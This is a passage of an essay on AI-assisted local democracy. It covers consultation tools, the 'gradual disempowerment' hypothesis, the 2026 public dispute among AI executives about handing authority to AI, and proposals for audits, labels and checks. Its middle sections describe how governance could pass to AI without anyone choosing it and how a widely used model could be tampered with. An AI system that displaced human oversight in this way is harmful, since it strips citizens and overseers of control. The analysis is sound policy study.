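These tools can do part of the work of a council committee. A nurse who would never have testified at a hearing can add a statement to Polis or explain her job to an AI interviewer. If others support an exemption, the council learns about the problem and a possible amendment at the same time. The Habermas Machine does more of the committee's work, because people criticise a draft, see it revised and sometimes change their minds.

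However, the tools cannot complete a bargain. An AI system could suggest trading bus lines for votes on the car ban, but it cannot pay for the buses or promise anyone's vote. People with the authority to make those commitments have to make them and keep them.

A consultation summary contributes least to deliberation if officials choose the question, approve the summary and then decide privately what to do. Participants have no more power than before, but officials can say that they listened to thousands of people. If the summary also leaves out the strongest critics, it may make officials appear to have more public support than they do. Noveck warns that consultation unconnected to action produces cynicism.

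Officials should not have to follow a summary of the views of whoever happened to reply. But they could explain why they rejected the main objections, just as Swiss councillors must give reasons when they refuse a citizenship application. Team Mirai partly does this for its manifesto, because people can see which of their suggestions it accepted, and voters can later judge the result. A government department that publishes a consultation summary is not elected, and may never have to say what it did with the replies.

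## What the loss of intermediaries would add to gradual disempowerment

A government department that ignores a consultation still depends on the public. Taxes on people's work pay for much of what it does, its staff are citizens, and its rules work only if most people follow them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments serving their citizens, and that AI could remove it. Under the paper's hypothesis, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces the human participation those systems needed, even if no AI system seizes power.

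### Six premises about the state

The part of the argument that concerns government runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments serve citizens partly because voters can remove them, and partly because they need citizens' taxes, labour and cooperation.
2. AI can do more and more of the labour, and the profits it generates can replace wages as a source of tax.
3. Governments have strong reasons to make this change. Rival states may gain an advantage by making it first, automated administration is faster and cheaper, and software that works as intended does not defy its superiors out of conviction.
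4. A government that needs its citizens less also loses less by neglecting them or restricting their freedom.
5. Elections, courts and parliaments can continue throughout, because nobody has to abolish them.
6. Citizens can therefore keep their formal rights while their influence shrinks.

For the first premise, Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that states invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

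Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give a formula, taken from the economists Korinek and Lockwood, that shows how far the second premise could go. The most a government can collect from taxes on work, as a share of national income, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is then about 46 percent of national income. If the workers' share fell to 20 percent, the maximum would fall to about 18 percent. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing the use of AI to make up such losses. That might rescue the budget, but the government would still have less need of its citizens' work.

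The fourth premise is easier to doubt. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and few could serve in an army, yet politicians court them because they vote. Elections evidently give people some influence that does not depend on their economic value. But pensioners live in states that still need most other adults, so we cannot infer from their position what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

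### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" when its government is funded largely by outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of by taxes on its people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no tax participate less in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. They think a government funded by AI profits might become similarly unresponsive to its people.

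Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy for decades before it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Norwegians also kept paying high taxes, so their government still depended on them, but the case suggests that established institutions can survive a new source of income. If so, it matters a lot whether a country has strong institutions before AI revenue arrives.

In another respect, the comparison may understate the danger. A ruler rich from oil can pay officials, police and soldiers, but still needs thousands of them to carry out orders, and some may refuse. AI could replace them as well as the taxpayers.

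### How the economy, culture and the state affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens who lose economic power may not be able to rely on the state to protect them, because the links between the economy, culture and the state can spread harm as easily as they correct it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking.

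The process could begin when companies replace workers with AI and become richer. They could spend some of the money on lobbying against limits to automation, and some on media that make automation look normal. Voters who accept that view might then elect a government that removes the remaining limits, and the companies would grow further.

Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, those people can still buy food and pay rent. But they now depend on a state they used to support, which gives it more power over them. Similarly, a government that protects citizens from manipulative AI content gains more control over what they read and hear. Kulveit and colleagues describe these as risks and have not measured how strong the effects would be.

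### People who can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* discusses refusal mainly in connection with soldiers and police, who can disobey orders, and also notes that officials use their own judgment when they apply the law. Extending this to deliberative intermediaries is an inference, though a natural one, because clerks, legislators and committee members can also refuse to cooperate, leak a document, delay a decision or ask why it is necessary.

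Intermediaries sometimes catch problems just by doing their jobs, as the North Carolina commissioners did with forged emails and the US House's lawyers did with AI-drafted bills.

Someone is also more likely to expose an abuse, or refuse to take part in it, when more people handle a proposal. If each person has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 87 percent with 40 people, but about 14 percent if AI does most of the work and only three people remain. The real difference may be smaller, because colleagues who fear the same boss often stay silent together.

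Human discretion protects against some abuses, but people can also refuse for bad reasons. A clerk may delay a foreigner's application out of prejudice, and a committee may block a reform to please a donor. Replacing such people with software that applies the law evenly could give citizens more of what they want.

### From summary to draft law

Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what existing law means. They do not say in what order this might happen, so the following sequence, which returns to the city's proposed car ban, is an inference from their argument.

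| Step | What the AI system does | What a doubtful official can do | Can the council easily go on without her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarises residents' replies | Read the replies and correct the summary | No, because she still has to write the law |
| 2 | Predicts what residents would say | Ask for a real consultation | No, for the same reason |
| 3 | Drafts the law | Point out faults in the draft | Yes |

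At the first step, an official who notices that the summary omits the home-care nurses can put them back. At the second, no nurse has written anything, so she has nothing to compare with the prediction. She would have to persuade her superiors to pay for a consultation that the prediction seems to make unnecessary. But the council still needs her to write the text, and if she refuses, it has to listen to her or find someone else with her skills.

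At the third step, the council can get a complete draft without her. She can still object, but her refusal no longer deprives the council of anything it needs.

The councillors keep their power for longer. The ban still needs their votes, so 26 of the 51 can stop it. But it is hard for them to know when they should, because nobody on the staff has learned the subject by drafting the law, and the councillors may have to rely on the system that wrote the text to explain it. A system that can predict residents' opinions can probably predict councillors' votes too, and whoever operates it could look for the version of a proposal that would get just enough votes to pass.

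Councillors would lose more if they let the system change the rules on its own, for example by closing more streets whenever pollution rises. They would then need a majority to stop a change, whereas before they could stop one by not voting for it. If cameras issue the fines, traffic wardens can no longer make exceptions, such as letting a nurse through.

Governments have already taken parts of the first and third steps. Britain and Canada use AI to sort consultation replies, and some congressional staff use it to draft bills. British members of parliament also appear to use AI to help write speeches, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants. None of this means that people have lost control, because they still check the summaries and correct the drafts.

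### Would direct votes or representatives protect people better?

If citizens are losing influence, frequent direct votes are an obvious way to restore it. The Swiss evidence partly supports this. Politicians there anticipate what voters would block, and they would have reason to do so even if the state needed nobody's taxes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, suggests more generally that the remedies for many kinds of disempowerment will be political, because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

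Kulveit and colleagues agree that faster and more representative democratic processes could help. But they doubt that direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. If AI systems shape what most people believe, a government that immediately does what most people want gives those systems more power.

A vote also needs people to carry it out. Swiss voters approved immigration quotas in 2014, but parliament did not implement them. Keeping the right to vote is not enough if officials, or the systems that replace them, can ignore the outcome.

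However, the public may lose control through its representatives. If all 51 members of a council consult the same AI model, they can all make the same mistake. Someone who wants to influence the city would need to tamper with only that model, and the public might not notice, because the councillors would still hold debates and cast votes. Voters who consult the same model would be no less vulnerable to its mistakes or to tampering.

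*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how this could happen to one person without changing that person's goals. It measures the loss as

disempowerment = what the person could originally have achieved alone − what the person can now expect to achieve,

judging both by the person's original goals. For example, a councillor might have been able to achieve results worth 70 points by her own standards before she had an AI adviser. If she has come to rely on the adviser and can now expect only 50, she has lost 20 points. A helpful adviser reduces the loss and could turn it into a gain. But under the model's assumptions, the result she can guarantee for herself whatever the adviser tells her falls as she relies on it more. She may be better off for years and still be in a weaker position if the advice turns bad.

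Some evidence suggests that people rely on AI this way in private life. *Who's in Charge?* found cases in which assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving users' values, and the users appeared to follow them word for word. It also found that conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time in user feedback data, though the cause is uncertain. Legislators have staff, opponents and journalists to challenge them, so they may be less likely to follow such advice blindly.

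### What gradual scenarios leave unexplained

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like this one treat society as largely passive. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but omit feedback that would slow it down. People form opinions about a new technology, organise for or against it, and sometimes riot. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI.

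Jedlička also argues that people's expectations can change the outcome. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A widespread belief that AI is about to take control could instead provoke enough resistance to prevent it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

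The criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition to defeat it, because companies and countries that keep humans in charge will lose to those that don't. They also suggest that AI-equipped police could prevent unrest. But they do not show that competition and policing would be stronger than organised opposition. Jedlička also acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, so his example is better evidence that people resist than that they succeed.

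Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge because their laws and institutions differ, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition will push them all in the same direction. Jedlička doesn't rule out disempowerment. He thinks it could proceed gradually for a long time and then end in a sudden revolt.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they argue that even very advanced AI will not produce a truly post-human bureaucracy. They compare language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise relations among people. They write that these models only loosely approximate human reasoning, which seems an underestimate after the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. But their comparison does not depend on that estimate, and it is a good reason to ask who owns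 and instructs a system that appears to govern by itself.

### The November 2026 dispute

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that could happen without anyone choosing it, but in November 2026 leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should choose it. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than humans. Mills attributed this to people familiar with internal discussions.

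The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. Proponents consider it irrational or even unethical to refuse to hand over control if AI can demonstrably prevent more deaths than people can. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, but that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

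Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

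Executives at rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual one a "terrible idea". Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to a follow-up by Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026).

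Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry privately expect AI to end up running governments and companies. He calls this the "silent consensus" and says people share it because they think this outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball rejects the consensus (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) illustrates the attitude with an employee of a large AI company who told her that permanent disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option after superintelligence.

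Although the executives quarrel, Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they oppose handing society over to AI. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task makes sense for cars and cancer drugs, but it is hard to apply to lawmaking. Summarising replies, predicting opinion and drafting a text are all tasks, and a council that delegates all three has handed over much of the work of governing without deciding to. Gradual disempowerment could therefore occur even if every executive keeps their word.

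### Signs for and against

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes, and how well democratic mechanisms influence results. The last measure is the most useful, because a country could use AI heavily and still do what its citizens want. The table lists more specific signs, inferred from the arguments on both sides.

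| What to watch | Would support the hypothesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties where taxes on work shrink | Governments restrict protest or voting | Governments leave them intact |
| Disagreements between the public and the government | The majority gets its way less often as AI use grows | The majority gets its way as often as before |
| Mistakes that auditors deliberately put into AI drafts | Most survive to the final vote | Officials or legislators catch most of them |
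| AI systems that the public rejects | Governments say they cannot manage without them | Governments withdraw them and continue to function |
| Countries that limit AI in government | They drop the limits to keep up with rivals | They keep the limits without falling far behind |

The deliberate mistakes are necessary because a low rejection rate is ambiguous. If a council accepts 99 percent of AI drafts, its members may have stopped checking them, or the drafts may be good.

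Ball offers some evidence against the hypothesis. He argues that people who held the silent consensus five or ten years ago would have predicted much more unemployment and disempowerment than has occurred, had they known what AI could do today. This suggests that institutions adapt more slowly, or resist more strongly, than the simplest version of the argument implies. But this evidence does not test the fourth premise, because governments still need their citizens' work and taxes. Ball also accepts that he could be wrong, particularly if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human-run ones.

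Economic growth and better public services would be weak evidence of whether citizens were losing influence over the state. Kulveit and colleagues think that in the early stages, growth and services could improve and crime and corruption could fall while citizens lose the ability to change how the state works.

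## Designing AI-assisted government that keeps checks in place

A city can use AI to read residents' messages and still leave the rest of the council's work to people, as long as it decides which people do what. *Work in Progress* (2026), a paper by Geoff Mulgan and Alex Fischer for the British think tank Demos, treats democracy as a system of connected functions. The table applies that approach to the five functions the council performed in the car ban example.

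| Function | Who could perform it | Failure it prevents | Cost | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | The council, or residents with enough signatures, with an independent check on wording | A leading or incomplete question | A slower start | The checker approves everything |
| Amending | A panel chosen by lottery | A popular text with a harmful gap | Pay, facilitators, experts | The panel gets one evening |
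| Giving reasons | Councillors, before they vote | Prejudice, or objections nobody has answered | Staff time | AI writes the reasons after the vote |
| Causing delay | A fixed wait and a second vote | Decisions made in short-lived anger | The problem continues meanwhile | Nobody examines the text during the wait |
| Answering for the result | Councillors, whom voters can remove, and the city, which residents can sue | Mistakes nobody has a reason to correct | Legal bills, excessive caution | Everyone blames the software |

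Who sets the questions in a consultation matters even when the software is the same. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025) describes two online consultations held during France's Yellow Vest protests of 2019, one run by the government and one by the protesters, both using the same company's software. The government offered four themes and a restrictive questionnaire, with no debate and no way to see which proposals were popular. The protesters offered eight themes, let people vote and argue, and ranked the proposals by popularity. If the problem with the government's version was the subjects it left out, checking the wording would not have fixed it, so residents also need a way to add their own questions.

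### Human review that is more than a signature

Several of these safeguards depend on people checking an AI system's output. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that officials may rubber-stamp a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to judge it, or because they want to reduce their own responsibility.

Software advice can fail to help even people who are paying attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants made decisions about pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made them more racially disparate.

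The same work lists remedies. Officials can record their own judgment before they see the system's, and managers can limit workloads to leave time to think. Officials can also give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the system, because requiring reasons only for overrides makes it easier to agree. Auditors can then examine a sample of the agreements.

Since 2 August 2026, European Union rules have required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), a spelling check or cursory approval does not count as review, and the exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change afterwards. Somebody must also hold legal responsibility for the publication, and the public should be able to find out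 who.

This test is used only to decide whether a text needs a label, but a city could apply it to every summary and draft that AI prepares for its council. Residents seem to want something similar. Participants in a public dialogue on AI in local government, reported by the University of Cambridge, called for independent evaluation from the start and for named people to be responsible for the use of AI. A named reviewer may still not have read the text, so the city would need to check some reviews itself.

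### Cooling-off periods and labels

Altman's proposals in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* deal mainly with campaigns. He proposes a cooling-off period before a vote, reserved for structured, moderated public debate. This gives opponents time to reply to a sudden surge of support. But the period does little good if the final wording appears late, as it did in Ireland in 2024, so it should begin only once the text is fixed. A campaign can still hold its persuasion until the last week, which is a reason to add a second vote for important decisions.

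He also wants all AI-generated political content to carry a machine-readable watermark and, on social media, a visible label. He concedes that AI models can already erase or alter watermarks with little trace. Even reliable labels may not help once a platform is full of synthetic content, because people would struggle to tell whether anything on it came from a human.

People can also believe a label and be persuaded anyway. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but their support rose by nearly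 the same amount as that of people who saw no label (a difference of 0.1 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0).

A small effect is therefore possible, but labels probably did not remove more than about a fifth of the persuasion. The 2024 experiment used policies that few people had strong views about. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites another experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI instead of a human.

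The European rules also have gaps. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty to label does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, even if they post a deepfake on social media. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, but a hobbyist who poses as a thousand invented neighbours may not be covered. Labels are worth having because voters are entitled to know where a message came from, but they do little to protect voters from being misled.

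### Liability and independent audits

Altman would treat large, coordinated fake campaigns as serious electoral offences and hold whoever funds or runs them strictly liable. Strict liability usually means that a claimant need not prove intent or negligence. Under such a rule, the broadband companies in the net neutrality case could have been held liable even though investigators found no evidence that they knew their campaign's contractors were faking comments. California's new law, by contrast, covers only people who act knowingly.

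Honest groups would bear some of the penalties. A tenants' association that hired a dishonest contractor could be ruined, while a large company could treat the penalty as an expense. Scaling penalties to a group's income and to the care it took would reduce this problem. But liability works only if investigators can find the sponsor, and nobody has publicly established who paid for the South Coast emails. Altman also admits that legislation is slow. Chile passed a cybercrime law in 1993 and did not add offences such as phishing until 2022.

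His proposal for independent auditors is more promising. They would have the authority and technical skill to examine AI systems used in campaigns and public administration, much as an electoral commission supervises elections. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) suggests what they should look for: whether the AI moderates some groups or ideas more severely, translates some languages better than others, or gives certain ideas more space in its summaries. An auditor could test this by submitting the same argument about the car ban in two dialects and comparing how the AI treats each version.

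An audit becomes a formality if the city chooses a friendly auditor or the supplier changes the model afterwards. The European rule on human review suggests handling the second problem by suspending the approval after a substantial update until the auditor has tested the new version.

### How much can an audit of proxies detect?

If residents let AI proxies vote for them, an auditor can pick some of the proxies' votes at random and ask the owners how they would have voted. The margin of error, at 95 percent confidence, is

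margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of owners who answer and p is the share who give a particular answer. The margin is widest when p is one half. Because it shrinks only with the square root of n, greater precision quickly becomes expensive.

| Owners checked | Margin for all voters | Margin for a group that makes up 5% of voters |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.9 points | 22 points |
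| 2,400 | 2.0 points | 9 points |
| 9,600 | 1.0 point | 4.5 points |

Checking 400 votes is enough to expose proxies that are wildly wrong, but not to settle a close result. In a city-sized version of the earlier example, 52 percent of voters supported a measure but only 47.8 percent of proxies voted for it. Among 400 owners, the auditor would find about 46 supporters whose proxies had voted no and 29 opponents whose proxies had voted yes. The net error and its margin of error would both be about 4.2 points, so about half the time the audit would be unable to rule out chance as the explanation. With 2,400 owners, the margin falls to about 1.7 points and the audit would almost always detect the bias.

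For a weekly vote, 2,400 checks per vote is about 125,000 a year. In a city of 100,000 voters, the average person would have to answer more than once a year, and many would not reply. If the people who ignore the auditor also ignore their proxies, the sample will miss those whose proxies are most likely to be wrong, and the formula does not correct for that. The auditor should ask owners for their own view before showing them the proxy's vote, since some would otherwise agree with whatever they were shown.

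An audit of this size is itself a good opinion poll. If the answers from 2,400 randomly chosen residents differ from the results from 100,000 proxies, the council should rely on the residents' answers.

### Representatives as designers and overseers

Rymon expects representatives to become "architects" of automated decisions. They would translate contested ideas such as fairness into instructions that software can follow, then justify those instructions to the public and answer for the results.

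To enforce the car ban, the council might let cameras issue the fines. Suppose that on one setting the cameras fine 20 innocent drivers a day and miss 100 offenders, while on another, which requires stronger evidence, they fine five and miss 300. Choosing between the settings is a political decision about who should bear the mistakes, even though it looks technical, and the supplier's engineers will make it if the councillors do not.

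Rymon's review also explains why this role has limits. Automated systems need clear, stable goals and many similar cases to learn from, so they are better suited to administering a policy than to choosing one. People who supervise software gradually lose the skill to do the work themselves. Representatives may later give a plausible explanation for a decision they do not understand, which falsely assures the public that someone has thought it through.

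Councillors are therefore more likely to succeed at designing the system than at supervising individual decisions, because they can debate a setting in public before it takes effect but cannot examine every fine. They could keep control by giving each automated rule an expiry date, so that the system stops unless a majority votes to continue it.

Some local governments have begun to treat their own use of AI as a political question. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 recommendations on how the county should use AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. In November 2026, The Portland Focal's *Portland City Council to Weigh One-Year Moratorium on New AI Tools* reported on a proposal to pause new AI tools in Portland's city government for a year. In the European Union, local action matters more because,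 according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main duties for high-risk AI systems in fields such as migration and access to essential services will not apply until December 2027.

### A trial in Camden

From September 2025 to March 2026, the London borough of Camden combined mass online participation with a small panel to ask residents what they would want from social care. According to Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026), more than 1,200 residents answered an open question online. A panel of 41, chosen by lottery from those interested, then heard from experts and proposed actions. More than 550 residents commented on the findings so far, and 30 panel members returned to write a final set of expectations, which they could amend before voting.

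The human parts of the process worked better than the automated ones. The council did not use the software's predictions of how residents would vote on one another's ideas, because the supplier had not resolved the council's technical questions. Another tool was supposed to let small groups manage their own discussions, but it still needed some human facilitation, and staff had to check its AI analysis by hand. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that between 83 and 93 percent of participants felt able to share their views in these sessions, although some people hardly spoke and there were long silences. Very few participants used an optional AI tool that answered questions from trusted documents. This is discouraging for Altman's idea of publicly funded AI tools that check facts and summarise ballot measures, though journalists and campaign groups might use them more.

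The council admits that it rushed the ranking stage. The panel had to rank 71 ideas in four rounds of ten-minute discussions, and participants may not have discussed all of them. The final expectations had much stronger support, between 83 and 97 percent. But some of them, such as acting respectfully and with kindness, are hard to oppose, so the high figures are little evidence of how the panel would have handled a real conflict.

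Anyone could answer the first question through an open link without signing in, and the £1,000 prize draw gave people a reason to answer twice. Repeat answers are a small problem when a council is collecting ideas but would be a serious one in a vote. Women also outnumbered men by more than two to one at that stage.

The official response was the least impressive part. On 6 July 2026 the cabinet noted the findings, according to Open Council Network. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) records that the cabinet also agreed to support a plan to influence national policy and recommended that the mayor consider a themed debate in the full council. The council has promised to review the residents' ideas for feasibility, but these decisions did not oblige it to accept or reject each expectation by a fixed date.

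### A design for weekly votes

Suppose a city of 100,000 voters wants to hold weekly AI-assisted votes without letting them replace its council. It could use the following procedure.

| Stage | Rule | In the car ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | The council or 1,000 residents propose it, and an independent officer checks the wording | The text says which streets would close and when |
| 2. Weekly vote | Only verified residents take part, and the result is advisory | 56 percent support the ban, and an AI summary links to the nurses' replies |
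| 3. Panel | Thirty residents, drawn from the electoral register, hear both sides and can amend the text | They exempt care workers |
| 4. Council | It votes within 60 days and publishes its reasons, including for any amendment it rejects | It accepts the exemption and pays for two new bus lines |
| 5. Delay | Two weeks if the decision is easy to reverse, or three months and a second vote if not | Removable barriers go up after two weeks, but demolishing a car park has to wait |
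| 6. Appeal | An independent person can change individual decisions, and a court can review the procedure | A nurse challenges a refused exemption |

The weekly vote gives the council a cheap measure of what residents think. Because the result isn't binding, people have less to gain by manipulating it. If the city allows proxies, it should publish their votes separately from those cast directly by residents. The panel is drawn from the electoral register rather than from the weekly voters, because people who vote every week are unlikely to be typical. The council can still bargain over bus lines, and voters can still remove its members.

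A right of appeal protects people the majority did not think about. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that even when an official uses AI with sound judgment, the people affected need room to understand, question and reshape the decision. For the nurse, this means written reasons and a reviewer who can grant the exemption. The appeal would be a formality if the reviewer only asked the same AI model again. She could not use it to overturn the whole ban because she disagrees with it, but she could challenge the ban if forged votes or a misleading question had tainted the process.

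The city could not put every weekly question through all six stages. Camden's trial had a delivery budget of £31,500, which excluded staff time and evaluation, and took nearly six months. On the same basis, 52 questions a year would cost about £1.6 million. If each took as long as Camden's trial, about 24 would be under way at any time. Sending one question a month to a panel would cost about £380,000. The other weekly results would serve as opinion polls, and the council could not use them to justify a new rule without completing the remaining stages.

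Separating reversible from irreversible decisions saves time where mistakes are easy to correct. If the barriers cause trouble, the city can remove them in an afternoon and will have learned something it could not have learned from debate. But failing to act can also be irreversible. The South Coast agency expected its heater rules to save lives, and some of those lives would have been lost during a long consultation. The council should therefore be able to act at once in an emergency, as long as the measure expires after, say, 60 days unless it completes the normal procedure.

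### Do checks protect those who already benefit?

Each added check gives someone another chance to block a change, and people who profit from the current arrangements need to block it only once. They also tend to have the lawyers and lobbyists to follow a proposal through each stage.

The effect can be large. Suppose each check independently approves 80 percent of good proposals and 30 percent of harmful ones.

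| Checks that can block | Good proposals that pass | Harmful proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 2 | 64% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.2% |

Of the harmful proposals that would pass two checks, five checks block nearly all, but they also block about half of the good ones that would pass. Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful proposals are and how much people suffer while they wait for the good ones. A city with dangerous air or unaffordable housing may lose more from delay than from an occasional mistake.

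This is a strong argument against giving every intermediary a veto, but it does not apply equally to all checks. In the city design, the panel can amend a proposal and the officer can correct its wording, but neither can stop it. Giving reasons slows the council without preventing it from acting. Only the council has a general power to refuse, though courts can intervene if the city breaks the law.

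A deadline stops the council from blocking a proposal by ignoring it. If the council has not voted within 60 days, the panel's text could go to a binding public vote. However, a council with too many proposals may vote on texts it has not read in order to meet the deadline. The limit of one panel a month helps prevent that.

When a rule has an expiry date, those who want to keep it must win a new vote. This suits emergency powers, trials and automated systems, but it works much less well for protections for minorities or the environment, because lobbyists could defeat a law just by preventing its renewal.

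Residents also need a way around a council that keeps refusing. If 5 percent of voters sign a petition within three months, the city could be required to hold a binding vote in which voters rank the original proposal, the panel's version and no change. A rich company could still pay people to collect the signatures. The courts should keep their power to protect individual rights whatever the result.

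Councils can give their own minorities a similar right. Portland has a rule that lets four councillors pull a bill out of committee, which limits a committee's power to block a proposal that most members would support. On 2 December 2026, the council voted 7–4 to narrow that rule, according to Windowbox's *Portland City Council AM Session transcript, Dec 02, 2026* (2026), and then sent the wider rewrite of its procedures to a second reading. There can be a good reason for such a change, since a bill that leaves committee early may not have been properly examined, but the change also benefits a majority that controls the committees. A city that wants to protect its residents' right to force a vote should put it in its charter, where the council cannot change it without asking the voters.
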